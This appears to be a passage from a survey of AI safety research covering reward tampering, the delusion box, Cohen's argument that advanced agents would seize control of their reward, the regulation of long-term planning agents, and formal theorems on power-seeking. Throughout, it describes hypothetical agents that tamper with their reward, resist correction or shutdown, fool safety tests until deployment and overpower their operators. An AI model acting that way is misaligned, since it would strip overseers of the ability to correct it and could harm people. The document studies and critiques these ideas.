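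Ring and Orseau also estimate how confident the reinforcement learning agent must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ its average reward per step without using the box. Using the box brings at least P per step on average. Leaving it alone brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that the agent would earn full reward in any world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

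P > P × r̄ + (1 − P)
P > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that honestly earns 0.5 per step needs to be two-thirds sure, and one that earns 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure. As in the warehouse example, an agent that already does well by direct work has less reason to try something else.

Even a myopic agent would use the box, because the box gives it reward at the next step. The horizon matters for what the agent does afterwards. Ring and Orseau study this by placing the agent's code inside the environment, where other things can alter it. In a simplified case, the code either stays as it is or turns into a "simpleton" that repeats one action and always receives a reward of 0. An agent with the box already has full reward at every step, so only a change to its code can reduce its reward. If it knows how its environment works, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose sole aim is to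 keep its code intact.

We can infer little from that equivalence about how such an agent would treat its neighbours. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent in a similar position might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, but their model does not determine which. The reinforcement learning agent would be well equipped for any of these because it can falsify its reward and leave the rest of its observations true. Unlike a human drug user, it keeps its ability to reason and its view of the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to give up their view of the world to get the same benefit.

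### Tampering with the reward function or with its inputs

The delusion box treats all ways of falsifying reward alike, but a designer who wants to prevent it has to know which part of the reward system the agent would interfere with. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, first released in 2019) distinguishes the sensors or other sources that supply information about the world from the reward function, usually a computer program, that turns this information into a number.

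An agent can tamper with its reward function by rewriting the program that computes the reward or by distorting the human feedback used to train it. Some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. An agent can instead tamper with the program's inputs. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stopped driving.

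Everitt and colleagues analyse both with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from the agent's actions, through whatever those actions affect, to its reward. An agent can have an instrumental goal of changing something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee the goal, since the influence along it may be zero.

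Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user standing on one square will correct it if the agent comes past. Two other squares are switches, one of which reverses the sign of the reward for rocks and the other for diamonds. An optimal reward maximiser sets the switches so that rocks and diamonds both earn positive reward, then pushes them all into the goal area.

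The remedy, which the paper traces to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, is to change how the agent scores the futures it imagines. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t and Θₜ for the reward function in force at that time. At time k, the two designs maximise different sums over later times t:

standard agent: sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
current-function agent: sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The current-function agent judges every future by the reward function it has now. It gains nothing by flipping a switch that adds a reward for diamonds, because its current function still gives them no value.

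This gives the agent the same reason to protect its goals as Omohundro's first robot, which values winning at chess. If the agent considers that a new reward function would change its later actions, it will avoid the user, whose correction would stop it collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues prevent this with an agent that plans as though its present reward function would govern all its later actions, even though it won't. Such an agent neither flips the switches nor avoids the user, so the user can correct it.

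The result holds only if the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions, and the reward depends on the state of the world, not on which function is in force. The first condition fails if other parties can read the function, because the agent may then gain by rewriting it to persuade them that it will cooperate. The agent also does not prepare for objectives it may receive later, and may act in ways that leave it unable to achieve them.

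An agent that optimises its current reward function can still tamper with that function's inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera, and an unaltered reward function will count them as real. Everitt and colleagues propose that the function should score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw image, because an agent that put the pictures there itself still has information about where the real diamonds are. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, and they leave practical algorithms and experiments to later work.

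Even a complete solution to both kinds of tampering would not stop an agent from seeking outside influence. An agent with a fixed, accurate reward for diamonds could still gain by acquiring a mine. The paper shows how to remove one reason for interfering with the world, but it does not cover the side effects of pursuing the intended task.

Another of its designs treats feedback as evidence of what the user intended. Such an agent has no reason to falsify the evidence, though it might seek more of it in undesirable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. The designers must also specify in advance how feedback relates to intentions, and if they get this wrong, the agent may ignore a genuine correction.

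### The box and the camera

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) ask what an agent would conclude if it had to work out for itself what its reward refers to. Cohen goes through the paper's example at length in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Suppose a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. The box is always right, so a badly chosen goal can't explain what follows. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the program's output as its reward.

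To earn more reward, the agent needs some idea of what reward depends on. One hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera sees. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the two numbers have always been the same, and every past reward fits both hypotheses equally well. More data of the same kind would not favour either one.

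The designers could try to distinguish between the two hypotheses by occasionally holding up a false number and pressing a button that means "ignore this one". But the agent's experience would also fit the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees except when someone is pressing the button. Cohen accepts that enough such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for an agent ever to consider, and would like to see research on the idea.

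The agent has a reason to find out which hypothesis is true, because its best plan depends on the answer. It should improve the world if reward depends on the number on the box, but if reward depends on the number the camera sees, a piece of paper with "1" on it would do just as well. The agent can test this by slipping a paper with a different number from the one on the box between the box and the camera. The reward will match the paper, because it is in fact set by what the camera sees, and the agent will discard the box hypothesis. From then on it acts to maximise the number that the camera sees.

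Whether the experiment is worthwhile depends on the horizon. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by improving the world, and needs 10 steps without reward to arrange the experiment, which therefore costs it 6 points. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can afterwards get 1 per step, a gain of 0.4. With probability q for the camera hypothesis and a horizon of H steps, the experiment pays when

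0.4q(H − 10) > 6
H > 10 + 15/q.

A horizon of more than 40 steps is enough when q = 0.5. The horizon must exceed 1,510 steps when q = 0.01, and 15 billion steps when q is one in a billion.

This sum leaves out the operators, who would presumably notice a piece of paper in front of the camera and switch the agent off. One of Cohen's interviewers suggests that the agent might instead overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replies that this would not be enough by itself, because under any hypothesis that fits the agent's experience, people could undo the change the next day. A plan that secures reward for a long time therefore also has to stop them.

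Once an agent controls its own reward and has set it as high as possible, it can only improve the chance that the reward stays there. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, lists asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" among the threats to the camera that reads the agent's reward. The agent can always reduce these risks a little further by using more energy. People need some of the same energy to grow food, and the article concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would leave them none.

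### Testing the six assumptions

The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information that is worth more than it costs.
3. It does not start out treating the camera hypothesis as far less plausible than the box hypothesis.
4. An experiment to tell the hypotheses apart costs it little.
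5. Some course of action open to it would bring enough power to secure its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

Cohen supports assumption 1 with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to guess early on what scores points and then check its guesses. The example is convincing for systems that take on new kinds of work and can observe how well they are doing. It is less convincing for a system that repeats one task, where a fixed routine may be enough, or for one that receives reward only during training.

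Assumption 2 is a claim about what developers are likely to build. Some possible designs violate it, including one of Cohen's own. He expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it, because an agent that never looks for useful information will do worse at hard tasks.

Assumption 3 fails for a chess program, as Cohen points out. The hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is very simple, while the rival hypothesis has to include a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a physical process that somebody could interfere with. A rational agent would give the rival so little probability that it would never use a move to test it. But a system whose work already requires it to understand computers and cameras can represent the camera hypothesis with almost no added complexity. General knowledge therefore makes an agent more likely to consider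 controlling its reward, just as it makes a purchasing budget easier to obtain.

The argument relies on intuition to settle an empirical question, which is how much probability a real learning system would assign to the camera hypothesis. If training reliably produced systems that considered only the box hypothesis, the later steps would not follow. Cohen doubts that highly capable systems would be so limited, since a system that commits to one of several equally supported hypotheses will sometimes be wrong and perform badly. But a system could consider many hypotheses about how to do its task and only one about what the task is.

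Assumption 4 also fails for the chess program, which would have to signal to its operators through pawn moves. A system with many possible actions should usually have experiments available that sacrifice little reward, though one that alarms the operators may lose it a great deal. The assumption also fails for a myopic agent, because an experiment uses up a large share of the short period over which the agent counts reward.

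Everything after the experiment depends on assumption 5. The assumption does not hold for a program that can only move shelves. It also fails by design for Cohen's earlier boxed agent, because each episode ends before the agent's actions can affect the outside world. For systems with wide access to computers and people, nobody knows whether a successful takeover plan exists. The interviewers point out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is hard.

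Other AI systems might stop an agent from taking over, but Cohen doubts that reward maximisers would make reliable guards. The agent could offer them maximal reward for ever in return for doing nothing, which is more than people could offer. This argument depends on the guards trusting the offer and satisfying the first four assumptions themselves. It does not apply to other kinds of guards, such as systems that only imitate people.

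Assumption 6 is close to true by definition if "sufficiently advanced" means advanced enough to win, and it adds little to assumption 5. A much stronger chess player can still lose from a bad enough starting position, so the hard question is whether people leave an agent in a position where it can win.

### Where an unbounded horizon comes in

Whether an agent that controls its reward competes with people for every resource depends on how long it needs that control to last. Cohen gives the example of an agent that can raise its probability of getting maximal reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. At one reward per second, a million years contains about 32 trillion rewards. If failure meant losing all of them, the improvement would increase the expected total by about 28 million rewards. For an agent that counts only one day of rewards, the same improvement would add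 less than a tenth of one reward.

Even a tenth of a reward is a gain, and Cohen notes that a reward maximiser has no built-in reluctance to use energy. But an agent with a one-day horizon gains nothing from a comet defence that takes ten years to build. Large, unfamiliar projects can also go wrong and interrupt the reward. For a similar reason, Cohen argues, an agent that was almost certain of its reward would hesitate to take its own computer apart. For a short-horizon agent, even a tiny risk of interruption outweighs protection against distant threats.

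A discount factor below 1 has much the same effect, even if the task never ends. At γ = 0.999, a reward 100,000 steps away is discounted to less than one part in 10⁴³ of its value. If each step lasts a second, that reward is just over a day away.

An agent with a horizon of one year could therefore have a strong reason to stop its operators from switching it off, but almost none to turn farmland into a shield against asteroids. Conflict with the operators requires only a horizon longer than the time needed to overcome them. The claim that people would have no energy left to live on requires an unbounded horizon, or one so long that each further unit of energy still reduces risk by a worthwhile amount. A shorter horizon offers only limited reassurance, because an agent could do enormous damage while overcoming its operators.

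### From reward maximisers to long-term planners

A long horizon gives an agent reasons to secure its position even if it has no interest in cameras or memory cells. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) based a policy proposal on this point in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. They argue that if people tell an advanced system to maximise reward and may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process when it can. The same incentive applies to what they call long-term planning agents.

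The Center for AI Policy's later interview, *Michael K. Cohen on Regulating*, applies the definition to any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the central example. But the goal could be anything people might obstruct, so the argument no longer requires the agent to question what its reward means, and assumptions 3 and 4 are no longer needed.

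The wider argument is less specific about the outcome, because a long-term planner might have a goal that people would be glad to see it achieve, whereas an agent that has accepted the camera hypothesis no longer has a reason to pursue what its designers wanted. Cohen says some long-term planners would be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build them.

*Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, explains why it is difficult to test whether these agents are safe. To learn whether an agent would escape human control if it could, testers would have to give it the opportunity, and it might succeed. They could offer a fake opportunity instead, but an agent that recognised the test would do best to behave well, pass, and wait for deployment. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen adds that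 such tests could work for years on less capable agents and still not show how the first agent to recognise them would behave.

This is a good reason to distrust a clean result from a capable agent, although a bad result would still be informative. The reasoning applies only to tests of behaviour, and only when the agent's horizon extends beyond the test. Researchers who could reliably read an agent's plans from its internal workings would not have to fool it.

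Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting. Cohen suggests in the interview that regulators could list the capabilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimate how much computing power and what kind of training would produce them. Systems below a computing threshold and systems that purely imitate people would be exempt. He accepts that the ban would stop some harmless systems, and thinks it should be loosened as the science improves.

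The boundary is hard to draw for language models. Cohen described the chatbots of 2024 as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owed most of their ability to imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, and there was no clear point at which a model stopped being an imitator. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of planning ability. *Position* (2025) argues that rules based on computing scale miss the risk from agents that plan over long periods, and proposes regulating how autonomously a system operates.

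### What regulators have done since

Neither California nor the European Union has adopted the ban in law. When Cohen gave his interview in September 2024, California was considering SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. Cohen thought the bill had little to do with loss of control, because it targeted events such as cyberattacks causing half a billion dollars of damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month.

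A year later, California enacted a law that does address loss of control. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) counts a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a source of catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. According to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, they must also report a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

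Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the transparency the law provides is not enough. The law holds developers to their own published commitments but lets them build a long-term planning agent of any capability.

The European Union goes somewhat further. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and keep their models below it, and loss of control is one of four risks they must consider. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying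 rules from 2 August 2026, with powers that include recalling a model.

Both systems rely on developers to measure the risk of losing control of a model, or to notice when a model deceives them. The *Science* article predicts that these checks will fail for the most capable long-term planners, so it proposes prohibiting such planners before anyone has to test one.

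## Theorems on power-seeking by optimal agents, 2015 to 2022

From 2015, a few researchers tried to turn Omohundro and Bostrom's informal arguments into theorems. They had to define resources and power exactly, and specify what share of all possible goals counts as "most". They assumed an optimal agent, so their results leave open whether a trained system would behave the same way.

### Why an indifferent agent takes resources

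In November 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced one of the earliest attempts at a theorem on power-seeking (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), divides the world into regions. At each step the agent picks an action for every region, and the region's next state depends on that action and its present state.

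The agent also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. Resources determine which actions it can take, and actions can use resources up, return them or produce more. Anything that makes new actions possible counts as a resource, including energy, a machine or the means of travelling to another region. When the agent stops, it scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores.

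An agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score, but it may still have a reason to use the region's resources. Suppose that the warehouse program is indifferent to a neighbouring meadow, which has room for solar panels. The panels take energy to build, but they eventually produce more than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan like this a "cheap lunch", because it may need some resources to get started but does not permanently reduce what the agent has.

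If the program has enough idle resources to build the panels, then at least one of its optimal plans uses the meadow. This holds even if the extra energy is useless, because building the panels doesn't lower the program's score. A stronger theorem applies when the energy is useful. If it makes possible a plan that scores higher than any plan that takes nothing from the meadow, then every optimal plan takes energy from the meadow.

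Giving the meadow a little weight in the program's score does not change this. If what happens to the meadow can change the score by at most 5 points, and the extra energy would add 8 points elsewhere, every optimal plan still uses the meadow.

The paper illustrates this with a toy world in which each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burned. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has zero weight and the other regions start with at least m zeros, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one. This is because the agent can raise its score by burning a bit there and using the energy to change a 0 elsewhere to a 1. If the region does have weight, the agent still leaves almost nothing there as it was. It changes the zeros to ones or burns them,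 regardless of what pattern of bits the inhabitants might have preferred.

In this model, the agent spares a region only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, and it trades only while trade brings in more than force would. Plentiful resources elsewhere make no difference, because the agent can take those too. Some critics of Omohundro had argued that a powerful AI would leave people alone because space has far more energy than Earth, or that it would trade with them because trade is profitable. Under the model, they would have to show that the conditions for sparing or trading hold, but the model includes no estimate of the resources an agent would use to overcome people who fight back.

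The theorems also implicitly assume a long horizon. The agent scores only the final state, so it loses nothing by spending 50 steps, or 50,000, on preparation. An agent that earns reward at every step, like the warehouse program, gives up reward while it prepares. With a discount factor of 0.98, it would turn down many cheap lunches that an agent in this model would take.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. They also acknowledge that their agent knows enough about the world to find the best plan, which no practical system does. They add that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, so the model can represent survival and self-improvement only crudely.

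### Measuring power without assuming resources

In an explanatory post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019), Turner objects that this approach has to assume that resources exist and that the agent's goals depend on them. Turner and colleagues make neither assumption in their paper, which they first released in 2019 and published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

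Turner and colleagues start from a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem, but leave out the rewards. The remaining model has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. They then ask which actions would be optimal across the many ways of assigning rewards to the states.

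Their main example is a small map, easiest to picture as a set of rooms. The agent starts at a junction with three exits. One exit leads straight to a dead end, where the agent stays forever. The left exit leads through a corridor to rooms A and B. The agent can stay in A indefinitely, but from B it must return to A at the next step. The right exit leads through another corridor to rooms C and D, and the agent can stay in either or move between them.

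The agent seems to have more power in room C than in room A, and more in room A than at the dead end. To make this exact, the paper takes up a philosophical view of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Each reward function stands for one goal. The POWER of a state s, in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday word, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s, and the formula averages over reward functions. It subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

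Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. At the dead end, the agent collects the same reward at every step, which is 1/2 on average. From room C, the agent can settle in whichever of C and D has the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so the POWER of C is 2/3 for any discount factor.

Room A takes a little more work. At the next step the agent can have the better of the two rewards, worth 2/3 on average. If the better one is in B, however, it has to be back in A at the step after that, and A's reward averages 1/2. Averaged over reward functions, the agent therefore gets 2/3 at odd-numbered steps and 1/2 at even-numbered ones, which with discounting comes to

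(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

For an agent that counts only the next step, this is 2/3, the same as in C. It falls to 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and approaches 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. The disadvantage of room A is that the agent can't remain in B, which makes no difference to an agent that counts only the next step.

### What "most" reward functions means

These figures depend on how one draws the rewards. If only the dead end ever gave a reward, it would have the highest POWER on the map. Turner and colleagues wanted a result that did not depend on this choice, so they compared each reward function with its own permutations. Permuting a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but reassigns them among the states. For example, three states with rewards of 5, 1 and 0 have six possible arrangements.

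In the paper's sense, an action is optimal for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of that function's permutations make the action better than the alternative as make it worse.

On the small map, going right never loses such a vote against going left. For example, a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in rooms A and B and 0 everywhere else favours going left. Swapping the rewards of A and C, those of B and D, and those of the two corridors produces a function that rewards C and D instead, which favours going right. The same swap turns each reward function that favours left into a different one that favours right, because the agent can do on the right anything it can do on the left. Functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right.

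The pairing does not work in reverse. For example, one function gives a reward of 1 in B and in D, and nothing elsewhere. The agent should go right, where it can stay in D and collect 1 at every step, because on the left it could be in B only every other step. Exchanging the two sides leaves this function unchanged, so the exchange does not produce a matching function that favours left.

"Most" is therefore a weaker claim than it sounds. It can mean a bare majority, and it gives a sensible goal the same weight as an absurd one made by shuffling its rewards. The paper acknowledges that people are more likely to write down some reward functions than others, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. It adds that designers may still find it hard to specify one without a bad incentive to seek power, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorems.

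### What the discount factor changes

With γ = 0, an agent at the junction considers only the next state's reward. If rewards are identically distributed, the left and right corridors are equally likely to have the higher reward, and the rooms behind them make no difference. With independent uniform rewards, each of the three exits, including the one to the dead end, is best for a third of all reward functions.

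An agent at the other extreme maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. With the same uniform rewards, going right is best for this agent under about 47 per cent of reward functions, going left under 29 per cent and the dead end under 24 per cent.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* has a simpler example in which one can follow the change all the way from one extreme to the other. An agent can take candy and then have candy for ever, or wait one step and choose for ever between chocolate and a hug. Waiting brings one step of the waiting state's reward, which averages 1/2, and afterwards the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. Its expected value per step is therefore

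(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6.

The reward for candy is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so this is also the probability that waiting beats candy. This probability rises linearly from one half for a myopic agent to two-thirds for one that does not discount future reward. A longer horizon makes keeping options open more likely to be optimal, but in a world this small, taking the candy at once is still optimal for a third of all goals even without discounting.

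The effect grows with the number of options. The same post describes a position in noughts and crosses where five of the available moves end the game, each with a different final board, and a sixth can lead to five others. If the agent cares only about which final board it reaches, each of the ten is equally likely to be the best. The move that prolongs the game is then optimal for half of all goals, and each of the other five moves for a tenth.

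The same argument applies to shutdown. Models of a task often represent a switched-off agent as a single state that it can never leave. If the agent could instead end up in any of nine other states, all equally good on average, shutdown is the best end one time in ten, and with 99 alternatives it is the best one time in a hundred. Turner and colleagues conclude from this that agents maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. In their example, the video game *Pac-Man*, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of possible ends. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, including those unrelated to the game's own score.

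The count applies equally to any other particular final state. It also shows, for example, that such an agent will probably not finish idling in the exact centre of a room. Shutdown differs because it rules out every other end state, whereas a robot can pass through the centre of a room and go on somewhere else. The conclusion also depends on representing shutdown as one state. If an agent cared about what happened in the world after it was switched off, the model would need many shutdown states, one for each way things might turn out, and the count could then favour shutdown.

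The paper has separate theorems for average reward and discounted reward. With a discount factor below 1, the theorems apply only if the options available after one action include an exact copy of those available after the other, with the same number of steps to each. The small map meets this condition, but few realistic environments would. For average reward, comparing the long-run outcomes each action allows is enough, because a finite delay doesn't affect an average over an endless future. Many more environments therefore qualify.

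It is less clear how far the average-reward results apply to an agent that discounts future reward. POWER changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gains POWER for an agent with no discounting also gains it at discount factors close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies at such discount factors tend to accumulate resources, but leave connecting the two cases to future work. How close γ must be to 1 also depends on how long the options take to reach. An agent that acts once a day with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of about three months, so it gives almost no weight to a million attractive outcomes ten years away, even though they count in full towards average reward.

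### Limits that the theorems leave

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021) proves the tendency in its title only under stated conditions, and gives a counterexample to the general claim. Turner had at first made that general claim. In a follow-up post, signed TurnTrout, he reports that Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found a problem with how he interpreted one of his theorems. Shah became a co-author of the published version.

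In the counterexample, one road leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, and another leads to a place from which it can reach only two of them. With rewards drawn uniformly at random and no discounting, the first place has a POWER of 3/4 and the second a POWER of 2/3. Yet the first road is optimal only a third of the time. The second road is the more direct way to the two end states they share, so the extra option is useful to the agent only when the third end state is the best.

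POWER is an odd measure for predicting an optimal agent's behaviour. It averages over goals as if the agent had yet to learn its own, but an optimal agent has one particular goal and knows what it is. The agent gathers POWER only where the way to its goal happens to lead through states that would be useful for many other goals. If it gathered POWER at every opportunity, it would never use that POWER to achieve its goal.

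The theorems also assume that the agent sees the complete state of the world, that there are finitely many states, and that the symmetries are exact, so a little irregular randomness can break them. The paper predicts that its main conclusions will hold in messier conditions but does not prove it. It also does not prove that other agents lose when one gains POWER. For example, a program that avoids shutdown by managing its battery carefully gains POWER without taking anything from anyone. The paper says that there is not yet a formal understanding of "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

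POWER can also count abilities that an agent has no way of using. Almost anyone could buy a winning lottery ticket by taking some sequence of actions, but we would not say that everyone has the power to win. An appendix to the paper therefore defines a second version of POWER, based on the best policy that the agent actually knows. In its example, an agent could reach five end states, but two of them require finding one correct action among astronomically many. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned how to reach the three easy end states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five.

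This second version is relevant to whether a narrow system has reason to become a general one. An agent can gain power in this sense just by learning what its actions do, without acquiring anything. The warehouse program would have more power after learning how contracts work, even if it never signed one. But the definition only measures this gain. To show that the program would choose to learn, we would still have to compare the reward it would lose from missed shipments with the reward it could expect later.

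In the doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) draws a much bolder conclusion than the paper. Turner argues that most goals conflict with people's, so an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, and predicts that most possible objectives would give such an agent a reason to take over the world. This argument treats the proportion of all reward functions that would have this effect as the probability that any one of them would, as though developers chose their reward functions at random.

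Turner's post defends this kind of reasoning with an analogy. If someone knew that typing random strings usually made their computer explode, they would not start typing a thesis just because a thesis isn't random. They would first want to know why the computer explodes. The analogy gives a good reason for caution, but it does not supply a probability. People who type theses without any explosions gain evidence that they could not get by counting random strings. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued that theorems of this kind fall well short of what arguments for catastrophe need. Turner, whose thesis extends the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal, added a note to the post in 2023 calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".

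### POWER in mazes

POWER is hard to calculate by hand for anything larger than a few rooms. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and several collaborators computed it for gridworlds, which are grids of square cells where an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is. They drew many reward functions at random, found the optimal policy for each, and averaged the results.

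On a three-by-three grid, the agent has more POWER in the centre, where it is at most two steps from any other cell, than in a corner, where it can be four steps away. In a maze, the pattern depends on the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.01, the agent takes account only of adjacent cells, so junctions all have about the same high POWER, dead ends all have about the same low POWER, and corridors fall in between.

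With a discount factor of 0.99, high POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Two junctions that had equal POWER for the short-sighted agent now differ, because one is at least ten steps from the far corner and the other is within seven steps of every cell. A larger and more irregular grid of 220 cells shows the same contrast. Harris suggests that far-sighted agents might come into conflict because they would all value the same few places, but cautions that experiments with single agents can't establish this.

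The concentration is also easy to overestimate. The colours on each heat map run from the lowest to the highest POWER in that picture, so they show the ranking of cells but not the size of the differences. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, neighbouring cells in an open maze therefore differ by at most 0.01. A far-sighted agent can walk wherever it wants, so its starting point hardly matters. Large differences in POWER require irreversible changes, such as the agent being switched off.

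Harris also writes that POWER always increases with the planning horizon. This is true in these gridworlds, where the agent can stay in any cell and so never has to give up a good reward, but not in every environment. In room A on the small map, a longer horizon lowers POWER from 2/3 to 7/12.

Later experiments in the series addressed the question the theorems left open, whether one agent's gain is another's loss. They put two agents in the same maze, one representing a human and the other a more capable AI. When the two had unrelated goals, they still tended to compete over which states were useful. In one maze, a far-sighted AI agent valued being able to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. But to do so it would have had to stand at the mouth of the corridor, which would have limited its own movement, and on balance it had more POWER elsewhere.

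Harris describes these results as direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis. They are better seen as calculations than as observations of behaviour, since the agents are optimal by construction rather than trained. They do show that two agents sharing limited space can compete without hostile goals, at least in some small worlds. They don't show how often this would happen in larger worlds, where agents have room to avoid each other.

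### States of the world or strings of output

All of these results depend on what counts as a state. In an online exchange with Turner, a reader of his work made this point with the example of a chatbot that sells things. If the state is all the text so far, every message makes the text longer and leaves the chatbot with as many possible replies as before. With independent and identically distributed rewards, every state then has the same POWER, and no action is optimal for most reward functions.

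The same trick seems to work on any environment. Adding a log of all the agent's past actions to the description of each state means that two different histories never lead to the same state, so the map of rooms becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere. If the log keeps recording attempted actions after shutdown, then shutdown also splits into as many states as survival. The reader found it absurd that adding a log, which affects nothing in the world, could remove an agent's reasons to seek power. A sales chatbot whose goal was to maximise total payments might still do best to send a message that led, through its effects on people and computers, to control over a great deal of money.

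Turner agreed that the theorems imply no tendency to seek power in the pure text world, and thought this was correct. The agent's words appear there whatever happens, so it can't be switched off or prevented from acting and has no power to gain or lose. A particular reward function might still favour taking over the world, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most reward functions. If people can shut the chatbot down, or if money lets it do things it otherwise couldn't, a correct model has to include those facts, and the branches are no longer equal.

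Turner replied that the action log changes which reward functions are being counted. A goal such as shipping orders depends on the state of the warehouse and ignores the log, so counting only such goals gives the same answer with or without it. Once rewards can depend on the log, nearly all possible goals are about the agent's own sequence of actions, and resources don't help with goals such as twitching constantly or always choosing the action whose name starts with the letter A.

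This answers the objection that the theorems contradict themselves, but it makes the tendency to seek power depend on a prior judgement that the agent's goal concerns the state of the world and not the actions it takes. That judgement is reasonable for a warehouse program that earns points for orders shipped, but less clearly reasonable for a system whose reward depends on a grader's opinion of each step it took.

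Another reader objected that the modeller's choice of states was subjective. Turner answered that the agent's design settles the choice, because a developer has to give the agent a definite set of inputs and actions, and the world then determines what follows from each action. The reader was not fully persuaded, since choosing the design is itself a decision. Both are right, because redescribing a finished agent cannot make it safer, but a developer who is still choosing what to reward can affect whether the theorems apply.

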